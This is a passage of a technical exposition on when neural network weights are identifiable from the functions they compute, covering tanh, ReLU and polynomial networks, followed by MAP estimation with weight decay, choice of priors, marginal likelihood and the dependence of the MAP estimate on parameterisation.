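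In 1994 Fefferman extended the result to any number of hidden layers. As Bona-Pellissier and colleagues summarise it, if two tanh networks meet a few generic conditions and compute the same function, they have the same depth and widths, and the same weights up to reorderings and sign flips.

*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) cites a proof that the identity tanh(t) = −tanh(−t) is the only source of redundancy in tanh networks. It shows that identities within single layers cannot account for all redundancy in ReLU networks, because some ReLU symmetries span at least three layers. To find a complete set of symmetries, it uses Łukasiewicz logic, which has more than two truth values.

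### How bends reveal the weights of a ReLU network

The function of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, and it bends where a neuron switches between inactive and active. Take a single neuron with two inputs,

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5).

The function 2·max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5) bends along the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, which determines the neuron's incoming weights and bias up to a common factor. Across the line, the gradient changes from (0, 0) to (6, 8). This jump has length 10, which is the outgoing weight, 2, times the length of the incoming weight vector, 5. If we remove the scaling freedom by setting the incoming vector's length to 1, the neuron must be 10·max(0, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 1).

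The bend alone does not show on which side the neuron is active. Since max(0, −z) = max(0, z) − z, reversing a neuron keeps its bend and changes the function only by a linear term. In this example, the zero gradient on one side settles the question. With several neurons, however, the linear terms can cancel:

max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) = 1 + max(0, −x) − max(0, 1 − x).

Both sides give a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, but no reordering or positive rescaling turns one set of weights into the other. Grillo and Montúfar credit an example of this ambiguity to Ramakrishnan's *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026). The cancellation requires an exact equality between weights, which randomly drawn weights almost never satisfy. Training can still produce it, because every network with one input and one hidden layer has such an ambiguity if its function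 varies but is flat at both ends.

In a deeper network, the bends also show which neurons come first. Let the first layer compute h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), and let a second-layer neuron compute max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1). The second-layer neuron switches along a path with three parts:

- For x₁ < 0, the path is the horizontal line x₂ = 1.
- Between (0, 1) and (1, 0), it is a diagonal segment.
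- For x₂ < 0, it is the vertical line x₁ = 1.

The path turns exactly where it meets the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, the boundaries where the first-layer neurons switch. When two boundaries cross, the one that turns usually belongs to the later layer.

The example also shows how bends can disappear. The output is zero below and to the left of the path, so the line x₁ = 0 produces a visible bend only above the point (0, 1). For special weights, the order of the layers can also be ambiguous. Grillo and Montúfar give a function with three bends that meet at a point. For each bend, they construct a network for this function in which that bend comes from the first layer and the other two come from the second.

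### Theorems for deep ReLU networks

The main theorems differ in which alternative settings they exclude. Rolnick and Kording (2020), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, built an algorithm that finds the bends by querying a network and reconstructs its weights from them. It worked on both trained and untrained networks. Its guarantee requires that the boundaries of every two neurons in adjacent layers cross and that the bends are visible in the output. Grillo and Montúfar point out that the theorem proves uniqueness only among settings that meet these conditions, so a setting that violates them might compute the same function. The theorem also does not determine on which side of its boundary each neuron in the last hidden layer is active.

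Phuong and Lampert (2020) excluded more alternatives for architectures whose layers never widen from input to output and that have at least two neurons in the input layer and in every hidden layer. Each of these architectures has weight settings whose function no other generic setting computes, except those obtained by reordering neurons and positively rescaling weights. Generic settings are all those outside a set of zero volume. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues note that the result requires two settings' functions to agree only on a chosen open region of inputs.

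In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) studied architectures in which no layer is narrower than the input. They call any redundancy beyond reordering and positive rescaling a hidden symmetry, and proved that these architectures have parameter settings without one. Grillo and Montúfar found a possible gap in the construction. It makes the boundaries cross, but does not appear to ensure that the crossings stay visible after later layers.

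Grillo and Montúfar's theorem is the strongest of the four because it compares a setting with all others, generic or not. It requires only that the input layer and every hidden layer have width at least two.

1. Choose each layer so that, within a small region, its neurons switch along nearly parallel boundaries and each boundary of the next layer crosses all of them.
2. Keep at least one neuron active in every later layer, so that no crossing disappears from the output. Small changes to the weights preserve these properties, so they hold on an open set.
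3. Remove the settings whose functions some non-generic network also computes. Non-generic settings have lower dimension, so their functions cannot account for the whole open set, and an open part of it remains.

The method fails when a layer has width one. Everything after that layer depends on a single number, so the later boundaries cannot cross in the required way. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with such a layer have no identifiable settings.

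### Functional dimension

The functional dimension of an architecture is the largest rank its Jacobian reaches over all weights and finite sets of inputs. For a ReLU network, rescaling limits this dimension to the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. Grillo and Montúfar prove that the dimension reaches this limit if no input or hidden layer has width one.

A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 parameters, with 3 × 2 = 6 weights and 3 biases in the hidden layer and 3 weights and 1 bias in the output layer. Subtracting one for each hidden neuron gives a functional dimension of 10. Counting from the bends in the function gives the same number. Each neuron bends the function along a line in the plane, and specifying a line takes two numbers, so the three lines take six. The strengths of the bends add three more, and the constant term adds one.

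Deng and colleagues obtain the same number by counting functions instead of derivatives. They ask how many functions are needed so that every function the architecture can compute with bounded weights lies within a distance ε of one of them. For the 2–3–1 network, this count grows in proportion to ε⁻¹⁰ as ε shrinks, so halving ε multiplies it by about 1,000 on average. With thirteen effective parameters, the factor would be about 8,000. Their theorem also covers convolutional and residual networks with hidden widths of at least two.

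In wide networks, scaling removes only a small share of the dimensions. Deng and colleagues estimate this share at about 1/(W + 1) for a deep network of constant width W, which is 0.2% for width 512. For a network with one input and one hidden layer, the share is close to a third. So when a wide network has far fewer outputs on the training set than parameters, rescaling explains little of the remaining freedom.

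### Dead, duplicate and mergeable neurons

Reducible networks have many more equivalents than the standard symmetries produce. For example,

2·tanh(x + 1) + 3·tanh(−x − 1) = −tanh(x + 1),

so one neuron can replace two. As long as both neurons remain, any outgoing weights a₁ and a₂ with a₁ − a₂ = −1 give the same function, and these pairs form a line. At the point (−1, 0) on that line, the second neuron has no effect, so its incoming weight and bias are also free.

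For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that converts every parameter setting to a standard form. It merges or zeroes redundant neurons, flips signs until the incoming weights of the remaining neurons are positive, and sorts these neurons. Two networks compute the same function exactly when their standard forms are equal. In an irreducible network, the equivalent settings are isolated points. In a reducible network, paths made of straight segments connect all the equivalent settings without changing the function. If half of the neurons are enough to compute the function, any two equivalent settings can be connected by a path of at most seven segments.

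The paths exist because a neuron with no effect on the output can temporarily hold a copy of another neuron. We set the spare neuron's incoming weights to those of the other neuron, gradually transfer the outgoing weight to the spare, and then clear the original. Three such moves swap two neurons without changing the function at any point.

ReLU networks have similar redundancies. Neurons that switch along the same boundary and are active on the same side can merge into one, because the function depends only on their combined effect. A single neuron can also split into parallel copies, which matters when a penalty is used to select one solution. A neuron that is inactive on every input has no effect, so its outgoing weights can take any value, and its incoming weights can change as long as it stays inactive.

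In tanh networks with one hidden layer, reducible settings have zero volume, so random initialisation almost never produces one. Farrugia-Roberts warns that they can still matter, because trained weights are not drawn at random and training may favour simpler solutions. An over-parameterised network may also have many more neurons than its final function needs.

### Extra freedom when every neuron is necessary

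Removing redundant neurons always removes the extra freedom in tanh networks with one hidden layer, but Grillo and Montúfar prove that it does not always do so in deep ReLU networks.

Their construction relies on the fact that ReLU outputs are never negative. Suppose that two neurons in the last hidden layer receive h₁ and h₂ from the layer before and compute

z₁ = h₁ + 2h₂ + 1 and z₂ = 2h₁ + h₂ + 1.

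Since h₁ and h₂ are at least zero, both neurons are active for every input. ReLU therefore never changes their values, and they behave like a layer with no activation function. If their outgoing weights to one output are v₁ and v₂, they contribute

v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ = v₁(z₁ + 0.1z₂) + (v₂ − 0.1v₁)z₂.

The right-hand side has a different pair of neurons with the same total effect. The new first neuron computes 1.2h₁ + 2.1h₂ + 1.1, which is also always positive. More generally, one can mix the two neurons with any 2 × 2 matrix close to the identity and compensate in the outgoing weights. Rescaling the neurons accounts for two of the matrix's four degrees of freedom, so two free directions remain beyond the usual symmetries.

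The network still needs both neurons, because together they supply a linear term that can have rank two when there are at least two outputs, whereas a single neuron can supply only rank one. To rule out every smaller network, Grillo and Montúfar compare dimensions. The functions in their construction form a family with two dimensions fewer than the full set of functions the architecture can compute. Removing any neuron lowers the dimension of that full set by at least three, so the smaller networks cannot compute every function in the family. The result holds for architectures with at least two hidden layers, at least four neurons in the last hidden layer and at least two in every other layer, including the input and output.

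A network's weights can therefore be unidentifiable even when no neuron can be pruned. The weight settings in this construction form an open set, so small random changes to them do not remove the extra freedom.

### How common identifiable weights are

Even when an architecture has an open set of identifiable settings, most of its settings may not be identifiable, and Grillo and Montúfar list the volume of the identifiable set as an open question. Deng and colleagues prove that almost all weights are identifiable for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in the sense that almost every setting with maximal rank is unique among such settings up to reordering and rescaling. They leave open which deep architectures have this property.

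The available experiments suggest that identifiable weights are rarer in deeper networks. Grigsby and colleagues estimated the functional dimension of different architectures at random initialisation. Their results indicate that the probability that a network has no hidden symmetries falls towards 0 as depth increases, and rises towards 1 as the width and input dimension increase.

A calculation explains part of this pattern. A neuron in the second or a later hidden layer is inactive on every input if its incoming weights and bias are all negative, because the values it receives are never negative. If a neuron has m incoming weights, and each weight and the bias is equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens with probability 1/2ᵐ⁺¹. The probability is 1/8 for two incoming weights and about one in two million for twenty. Adding layers creates more neurons that may be permanently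 inactive, while widening the layers rapidly reduces the probability for each neuron.

For a trained ReLU network, computing the rank of the Jacobian on many random inputs can reveal extra continuous freedom in the parameters, but not distant parameter settings that give the same function. For example, a network with 2 hidden neurons and 7 parameters, including an output bias, can compute the ramp max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1). Its Jacobian reaches the maximum rank of 5, yet flipping the signs of both neurons' input weights and biases and adjusting the output bias gives the same function.

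### Polynomial activations

Stronger results exist for networks whose activation function is a power, zʳ. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) studies these networks with and without biases. Because (cz)ʳ = cʳzʳ, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and any bias by a non-zero number c and dividing its outgoing weights by cʳ leaves the network's function unchanged. If the layers never become wider from input to output, then under mild conditions almost every parameter setting has at most finitely many equivalents beyond reorderings and rescalings. This result covers all settings outside a set of zero volume, whereas the ReLU theorems for deep networks cover only an open set.

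The proof reduces a deep network to pairs of successive layers. For a network without biases that has d₀ inputs, d₁ hidden neurons and d₂ outputs, Usevich and colleagues show that almost all weights are unique up to reordering and rescaling if

r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₁, d₂)) / (min(d₀, d₁) − 1),

with d₀ and d₁ at least 2 and r at least 2. For three inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, the bound is 2, so squares are enough. With only one output it is 3. Squares can indeed fail in that case, because

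z₁² + z₂² = ((z₁ + z₂)/√2)² + ((z₁ − z₂)/√2)².

This identity replaces the two hidden neurons with a rotated pair, and any other angle works too. A second output removes this freedom for almost all weights because it combines the same two squares in different proportions.

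## Choosing a prior and computing the MAP estimate

When the data do not determine the weights, a prior can still rank the possible settings. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the weight setting with the highest posterior density. Most regularised training amounts to a search for this estimate, although people rarely state the prior.

### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Bayes' rule gives the posterior density of the weights w given the data D:

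p(w | D) = p(D | w)·p(w) / p(D).

The denominator does not depend on w, so the MAP estimate minimises

−log p(D | w) − log p(w).

With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the first term is the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Suppose that under the prior the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance τ². The second term is then ‖w‖²/(2τ²), plus another constant. Multiplying everything by σ² gives the objective

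½ Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w))² + (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ = σ²/τ².

This is least squares with weight decay. The decay is strong if the data are noisy or the prior is narrow. In classification, the first term is the cross-entropy loss, which has no noise variance, so λ is 1/τ². Many programs average the loss over the n training examples instead of summing it, so the same prior corresponds to a weight-decay setting of λ/n. With 1,000 examples, a setting of 0.01 means λ = 10.

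A Laplace prior gives each weight a density proportional to exp(−|w|/b). The same steps turn it into the L1 penalty, (σ²/b)·Σ|wᵢ|. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) lists both correspondences as the standard interpretation of regularised training.

The two priors can favour very different weights. In the one-observation regression, an L1 penalty of strength 1 gives (0, 2.25), and as its strength goes to zero the estimate approaches (0, 2.5). Only the second weight is nonzero because changing it affects the output twice as much as changing the first by the same amount. A Gaussian prior gives nonzero values to both weights.

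### One solution in linear regression

With weight decay, linear regression has exactly one MAP estimate, even if it has more weights than observations. A minimum exists because the objective is continuous and the penalty grows without limit as the weights grow. To see that there is only one, suppose two different weight vectors u and v both minimise the objective, and let m be their midpoint.

1. The model is linear in its weights, so each prediction at m is the average of the predictions at u and v. Squaring is convex, so the squared error at m is at most the average of the squared errors at u and v.
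2. The penalty at m is strictly below the average, because ‖m‖² = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/2 − ‖u − v‖²/4.
3. The objective at m is therefore below the supposed minimum by at least (λ/8)‖u − v‖², which is a contradiction.

For example, (5, 0) and (−3, 4) both fit the observation exactly and have a squared norm of 25. Their midpoint, (1, 2), also fits exactly, but its squared norm is only 5.

An objective is strictly convex if its value at the midpoint between any two distinct points is strictly less than the average of its values at those points. The L1 penalty is convex but not strictly convex, so the proof does not cover it.

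For the one-observation regression, setting the derivatives to zero gives

(w₁, w₂) = 5/(5 + λ) · (1, 2).

With λ = 1 the estimate is (0.83, 1.67), which predicts 4.17 instead of 5. As λ goes to zero, the estimate approaches (1, 2), the minimum-norm solution (the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights).

This limit is unique, but the data alone do not determine it. If the prior variances are 4 for w₁ and 1 for w₂, the penalty is proportional to w₁²/4 + w₂², and as it weakens the estimate approaches (2.5, 1.25), which fits the observation just as well. Changing the prior mean has a more direct effect. A Gaussian prior centred on any point on the line, such as (3, 1), gives that point as the estimate. Even as the prior's strength goes to zero, its shape still determines which exact fit the estimate approaches, so a weak prior is not neutral.

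Changing an input's units has the same effect as changing the prior variance of its weight. If we measure the first input in units half as large, the observation becomes x = (2, 2) and the minimum-norm solution is (1.25, 1.25), which is again (2.5, 1.25) in the old units. Standardising the inputs before training is therefore also a choice of prior.

*Bayesian Interpolation* (MacKay, 1992) gives the general pattern for linear models. Along an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue e, where X is the matrix of inputs, the MAP estimate is e/(e + λ) times the least-squares value. The regression has eigenvalue 5 in the direction (1, 2), so with λ = 1 the estimate is 5/6 of the least-squares value. In the direction (−2, 1) the eigenvalue is 0, and the estimate stays at the prior mean. MacKay concludes that the regulariser alone determines the parameters in directions with eigenvalue 0.

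### What carries over to networks

The existence argument also applies to any network whose outputs are continuous in its weights. Without a penalty, the loss may have no minimum. For example, if a classifier separates its training classes perfectly, scaling up its output weights keeps lowering the cross-entropy loss.

The argument fails for batch normalisation without the small constant added to the variance, because the output is not continuous at zero weights. Shrinking a neuron's incoming weights then lowers the penalty without changing the function, so there is always a slightly better setting.

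Weight decay also removes the scaling freedom of ReLU networks. Let a be the norm of a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias, and b the norm of its outgoing weights. Rescaling by c > 0 changes their part of the sum of squares to c²a² + b²/c². The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives

c²a² + b²/c² ≥ 2ab,

with equality only if ca = b/c. The function is the same for every c, so a MAP estimate must have balanced neurons, whose incoming and outgoing norms are equal. An L1 penalty fixes the scale in the same way, with sums of absolute values in place of norms.

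By the inequality, the penalty in the two-weight network is at least λp, where p = w₁w₂, and it equals λp when w₁ = w₂. The MAP estimate therefore minimises ½(1 − p)² + λp, which gives p = 1 − λ if λ is below 1. With λ = 0.1, the only MAP estimate is w₁ = w₂ = √0.9 ≈ 0.949.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output at x = 1 | Half squared error | Penalty, λ = 0.1 | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 0.01) | 1 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
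| (2, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.2125 | 0.2125 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0.949, 0.949) | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.095 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first three rows compute the same function, and only the prior distinguishes between them. As λ goes to zero, the estimate approaches (1, 1). With prior variances of 4 and 1, it would approach (1.41, 0.71), which still gives the function max(0, x). In the regression, the same change of prior altered the function. So a weak prior selects only the weights when the data determine the function, but it also affects the predictions when they don't.

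Penalising the squares of two factors has the same effect as penalising the absolute value of their product, which is why weight decay can set whole products to zero. In the two-weight network this happens once λ reaches 1. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization, Weight Decay, and Adaptive Learning Rate* (2026) uses this effect deliberately, writing each parameter as a product of several factors and decaying the factors to drive unneeded parameters to zero. It also gives cases in which training the same factors without weight decay leaves most parameters non-zero, however long training lasts.

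Step 1 of the uniqueness proof fails for networks because averaging two weight settings does not in general average their outputs, as we saw earlier with the settings (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). With λ = 0.1, the penalty falls from 0.2125 to 0.156 at their midpoint, as step 2 requires, but the half squared error rises from 0 to 0.158, so the objective is higher than at either setting. The two-weight network does have a unique MAP estimate, but showing this took a separate calculation. In larger networks, weight decay leaves at least the symmetries that preserve the sum of squared weights, such as reordering hidden units.

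Because the objective is not convex, training may also miss the MAP estimate. If gradient descent starts the two-weight network at (−1, 1), the neuron is inactive on the only observation, so only the penalty contributes a gradient and both weights shrink towards zero. The objective then approaches 0.5 instead of its minimum, 0.095. The software paper *laplax* (2025), which treats regularised training as MAP estimation, notes that exact MAP estimates are hard to obtain in deep learning. It is safer to call trained weights an approximate MAP estimate, or a point where the penalised loss is low.

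### Which Gaussian?

Using a single λ for all weights gives them all the same prior variance. If the output weights of a layer with m neurons all have variance τ², the variance of the network's output under the prior grows in proportion to m. In a wide network, a modest prior variance for each weight can therefore produce a very large variance in the output.

Dividing the prior variance by the layer's width prevents this. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes a common choice of this kind, reusing the distribution of the random initial weights as the prior. That distribution is Gaussian with mean zero, and each weight's variance is a constant divided by the width of the preceding layer. The matching penalty is therefore heavier for weights on connections out of wider layers.

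Such a prior at least gives the outputs a sensible size, but it is harder to say what anyone believes about one particular weight. *FSP-Laplace* (2024) calls it virtually impossible to state a prior over weights, because weight space is not interpretable. Most people choose the form of the prior by convention and use data to set its strength.

### Setting λ with validation data

The usual way to choose λ is to hold back some examples as validation data, train with several values of λ, and keep the value with the lowest validation error. This needs no probabilistic assumptions, and it measures how well the model predicts, which is what most users care about.

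The best weight decay can be far from the conventional value of 0.1. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens. They tuned the weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data until no single change improved the validation loss. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the model with 300 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest. With the conventional value, the largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters. With tuned values, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. These weight decays are settings of AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks the weights directly at each step, so they are not values of λ in the penalty above.

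Later work found the same for other training methods. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applied a weight decay tuned on ordinary language models to diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. With 100 million distinct tokens, the two kinds of model's validation losses became similar (3.42 and 3.48).

Stronger weight decay is not always better. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compared decay values of 0.1 and 1.0. The higher value cut a fitted measure of overfitting on repeated data by about 70%, but it raised the loss at every compute budget when the models saw each example only once. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), the best value for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter was between 0.5 and 1.0, while for a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 beat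 both 0.3 and 1.0. This is roughly what one would expect, since a prior should matter less as data accumulate. It also means that a decay value copied from another project carries no information about the current model's weights.

The best weight decay also depends on how the network will be used. Kim and colleagues built ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, and found that large ensembles did best with less weight decay per network than a single network needed. Validation had selected networks that worked well as part of a particular predictor, which is not the same as selecting the most plausible weights.

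Tuning λ also does not change the prior's shape. In the regression with equal prior variances, every λ gives a multiple of (1, 2). Suppose the true weights are (2.5, 1.25) and the validation example is x = (1, 0) with y = 2.5. The prediction is 5/(5 + λ), so the best choice is λ → 0, which still gives only 1. To do better, one would also have to tune the ratio of the two prior variances.

### Setting λ by marginal likelihood

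The marginal likelihood, or evidence, allows one to set λ without validation data. It is the probability density of the training outputs after averaging over all weights that the prior allows:

p(D | τ²) = ∫ p(D | w)·p(w | τ²) dw.

A narrow prior gives a low marginal likelihood if no weights near zero fit the data. A very wide prior also gives a low marginal likelihood, because it spreads its probability over many data sets that did not occur. Maximising the marginal likelihood therefore selects a prior variance between these extremes.

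In the regression with noise variance 1, the output w₁ + 2w₂ + ε is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 + 5τ². Its density at the observed value 5 is highest when the variance is 5² = 25, so τ² = 24/5 = 4.8 and λ ≈ 0.21. The MAP estimate is then approximately (0.96, 1.92).

| Prior variances of w₁ and w₂ | Marginal likelihood of y = 5 | MAP estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.020 | (0.83, 1.67) |
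| 4.8 and 4.8 | 0.048 | (0.96, 1.92) |
| 12 and 3 | 0.048 | (2.4, 1.2) |
| 100 and 100 | 0.017 | (1.00, 2.00) |

The second and third priors have exactly the same marginal likelihood, because both give the output a variance of 25. The method can set the prior's overall scale, but a single observation cannot identify its shape, just as it cannot identify the weights. The user must still choose a point along the line. If the noise variance σ² is also unknown, the observation cannot separate noise from signal either. The marginal likelihood then depends only on σ² + 5τ², so every λ from zero to infinity corresponds to an optimal pair of variances.

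With more data the procedure works better. MacKay shows that, at the optimum,

τ² = ‖w‖²/γ, where γ = Σ e/(e + λ)

and the sum runs over the eigenvalues e of XᵀX. The number γ counts how many parameters the data determine well. For the regression it is 5/5.21 = 0.96, so the data determine almost one of the two parameters. The formula also gives a way to compute the optimum: guess τ², find the MAP estimate, and update. Starting from τ² = 1, the first three updates give 4.17, 4.77 and 4.80.

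MacKay tested the method on a curve-fitting problem with 60 basis functions. The marginal likelihood gave a clear range of 1.3 to 5.0 for the regularisation constant. The values that minimised the error on two test sets were more spread out, although each test set was more than twice the size of the training set. MacKay also admitted that he was at first uncomfortable choosing a prior after seeing the data. The proper procedure is to average over all values of τ². Using only the best value is a good approximation if the marginal likelihood has a sharp peak, but with one observation the peak is broad.

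For networks, MacKay lists four advantages of using the evidence over validation. All the data can go into training, the constants can be adjusted during training, the criterion is not noisy, and its gradient can be used to set many constants at once. The last advantage matters if each layer has its own prior variance. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) reports that the evidence correlates well with generalisation if the model suits the problem. *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks* (Wolpert, 1992) objects that one can average over the unknown constants exactly, with a closed formula, and that the MAP estimate from the evidence procedure consists entirely of approximation error.

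The integral over a network's weights has no simple form, so one usually approximates the posterior by a Gaussian around the trained weights. Weight symmetries give the posterior several equivalent peaks, and the Gaussian covers only one of them, so MacKay multiplies the resulting estimate of the integral by the number of equivalent peaks. This factor does not affect the choice of λ, but it does affect comparisons between networks of different widths.

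The second, more serious difficulty is that the approximate marginal likelihood changes when one rescales a ReLU neuron, as Pal and Rai (2026) show in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*. They derive a formula for the best prior variance in the two-weight network. With noise variance 1 and the observation x = 1, y = 1, the formula gives about 2.4 at the weights (1, 1), 4.5 at (2, 0.5) and 10,000 at (100, 0.01), although all three compute the same function. To fix this, they rescale each neuron to a fixed ratio of incoming to outgoing weights before computing the marginal likelihood.

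At an exact MAP estimate with equal prior variances, weight decay has balanced the neurons, so this ambiguity does not arise. It affects networks that were trained with little or no weight decay or stopped early, which include many that people apply the method to after training.

### The MAP estimate depends on the coordinates

Suppose that a positive parameter θ has the posterior density θe^(−θ). Its derivative is (1 − θ)e^(−θ), so the density peaks at θ = 1. Now describe the same parameter by φ = log θ. A small interval of φ with length dφ covers an interval of θ with length θ·dφ, so the density of φ is

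θ · θe^(−θ) = θ²e^(−θ),

which peaks at θ = 2. Nothing about the model, the data or the posterior probabilities has changed. The probability that θ is below 1, for instance, is 26% in both descriptions. Only the location of the highest density has moved, because a density measures probability per unit of length and the two descriptions measure length differently.

In general, a change of coordinates divides the density by the absolute value of the change's Jacobian determinant. This determinant is constant for a linear change, so the peak stays in place. The maximum likelihood estimate never moves, because the likelihood is not a density over the parameters.

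The change of units in the regression, by contrast, moved the estimate because we applied the same penalty in the new units, which means a new prior. Both effects occur in practice. Suppose we fit a one-weight model with output px, where p is positive, to the observation x = 1, y = 1. Weight decay on p gives p = 1/(1 + λ). The two-weight network computes the same functions for positive inputs, but decay on its two weights gives p = 1 − λ. For λ = 0.5, the estimates are 0.67 and 0.5.

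Qiu and colleagues point out that a change of coordinates can move the MAP estimate to any chosen value θ₀, whatever the data are, because the density of the new coordinate (θ − θ₀)³ is infinite at θ₀. In a milder example, they fitted a smooth curve with a linear model and a Gaussian prior, then refitted it with each weight replaced by its reciprocal, converting the prior so that the probabilistic model stayed the same. The MAP estimate had many weights near zero in the original coordinates, but in the new ones the weights stayed away from zero and the curve was visibly less smooth.

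*Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) regards the problem as subtle but avoidable by dividing the parameter space into meaningful discrete cells. That helps if the application supplies the cells, as when a measuring instrument has a known resolution. For network weights, one still has to choose the cells, and cells of equal width in θ give a different answer from cells of equal width in log θ.

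The dependence on parameterisation is most damaging when we estimate the prior's variance together with the weights. In the regression, suppose we take a flat prior on τ and maximise the joint density of w₁, w₂ and τ. The density contains the factor 1/τ², so it grows without limit at w = 0 as τ goes to zero, and the estimate collapses to zero weights. If we instead write w = τξ and maximise over ξ and τ, the factor disappears. The objective then improves as τ goes to infinity and ξ shrinks, which leads to an exact fit with no regularisation. Maximising the marginal likelihood gives τ² = 4.8 in both parameterisations, because it integrates over the weights.

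Dunlop, Helin and Stuart (2019), in *Hyperparameter Estimation in Bayesian MAP Estimation*, studied the same two descriptions for linear problems with plentiful, precise data. They proved that joint MAP estimation can recover the prior's constants in the first description but not in the second. Maximising the marginal likelihood also recovers them, and is more robust to noise than joint MAP estimation in the first description.

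### The most probable function

If the weights are only a means to an end, one could look for the most probable function instead. Wolpert (1993), in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights*, showed that this requires a correction to the training objective. Suppose that a region of weight space maps to a very small region of functions, because changing the weights there hardly changes the outputs. The functions in that small region then have a high density. In the notation of Qiu and colleagues, the objective to maximise is

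log p(D | w) + log p(w) − ½ log det M(w),

where M(w) is the average of JᵀJ over a chosen distribution of inputs and J is the Jacobian.

One of Wolpert's examples shows how large the correction can be. Each input activates a single weight w, and the output is tanh(w). If w has a Gaussian prior with variance 2.5, the most probable weight before any data arrive is 0, which gives an output of 0. But the density of the output peaks near ±0.9999, where w is about ±5, because tanh maps all large weights to a tiny range of outputs near ±1.

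Wolpert shows that absorbing the correction into the prior and training as before does not work. Redefining the prior would make the old training objective correct for the most probable function, but it would also change the average prediction over the posterior, which is the same in all coordinates and needs no correction.

Symmetries cause a worse problem. If two neurons in a layer are identical, a small change in one can cancel a small change in the other, which creates a free direction. The matrix M is then singular, so its determinant is zero and the corrected density is infinite, whatever the data are. Qiu and colleagues prove that this happens at every parameter setting that a non-trivial linear symmetry of the network leaves unchanged. Swapping two neurons is such a symmetry in almost any network, so nearly all networks have such points. Wolpert had already found some of these cases,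 including hidden neurons with no outgoing weight. He took them as an argument for pruning and weight sharing, but required the prior to fall to zero at such points so that the data would still affect the estimate.

ReLU rescaling makes M singular everywhere, so Qiu and colleagues replace the determinant with the product of the non-zero eigenvalues. This removes the infinity, but the density still depends on which of the equivalent weights are used. For the two-weight network at x = 1, the product is w₁² + w₂², so the corrected density differs between (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), even though both give the same function. A true density over functions would have to add up the contributions from the whole curve of equivalent weights.

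Even a correct density would not always help. If we consider only positive inputs, the two-weight network computes zero whenever w₁ ≤ 0. Half of the prior probability is then on the zero function, so its density is infinite. It remains the most probable function even after we observe y = 1.

### A cheaper approximation, and work since

Even without these infinities, the determinant would take far too much computation for large networks. Qiu and colleagues propose an approximation called L-MAP. They add a constant ε to the diagonal of M and assume it is much larger than M's eigenvalues. The logarithm of the determinant is then approximately the trace of M divided by ε, plus a constant. To estimate the trace, they perturb the weights at random and measure how much the outputs change, which takes only additional forward passes.

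The approximation loses the invariance that motivated the method, because the trace of M changes under rescaling. In the two-weight network on positive inputs, the trace is proportional to w₁² + w₂², so L-MAP just adds more weight decay.

L-MAP's measured gains were small. It had a lower error than ordinary MAP on seven of eight standard regression data sets. On white-wine quality ratings, the normalised error fell from 0.758 to 0.714. For a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10, the negative log-likelihood improved from 0.18 to 0.15, but accuracy rose only from 96.3% to 96.4%, a difference no larger than the standard errors. The full correction had done better in a synthetic problem whose prior and noise level matched the process that generated the data, but it underfitted badly when Qiu and colleagues assumed ten times the true noise level. They concluded that looking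 for likely functions rather than likely weights helps less without a well-motivated prior.

Earlier in the same year as those experiments, *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) had described the determinant as infeasible to compute for large networks. Its method keeps weight decay and adds a second penalty on the network's outputs at chosen inputs, which pulls the function towards zero where there are no data. A later method, *FSP-Laplace*, replaces the prior over weights with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the user can specify properties such as smoothness or periodicity. An infinite-dimensional space of functions has no ordinary probability density, so the paper defines the MAP estimate as a limit. The method works best on scientific data for which people know such properties, and the paper leaves open how to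 find good priors over functions for images.

Another approach keeps the weights but removes some of their ambiguity. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to approximate posteriors that give different densities to weight settings with the same function. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) treats weight settings as a single point if they are connected by a smooth path along which predictions on the data stay the same. Under that definition, the curve w₁w₂ = 1 becomes one point, and so does the line of exact fits in the regression, even though its members disagree on other inputs. Pal and Rai's balancing step is a practical version for ReLU scaling that uses a fixed rule to choose one member of each family.

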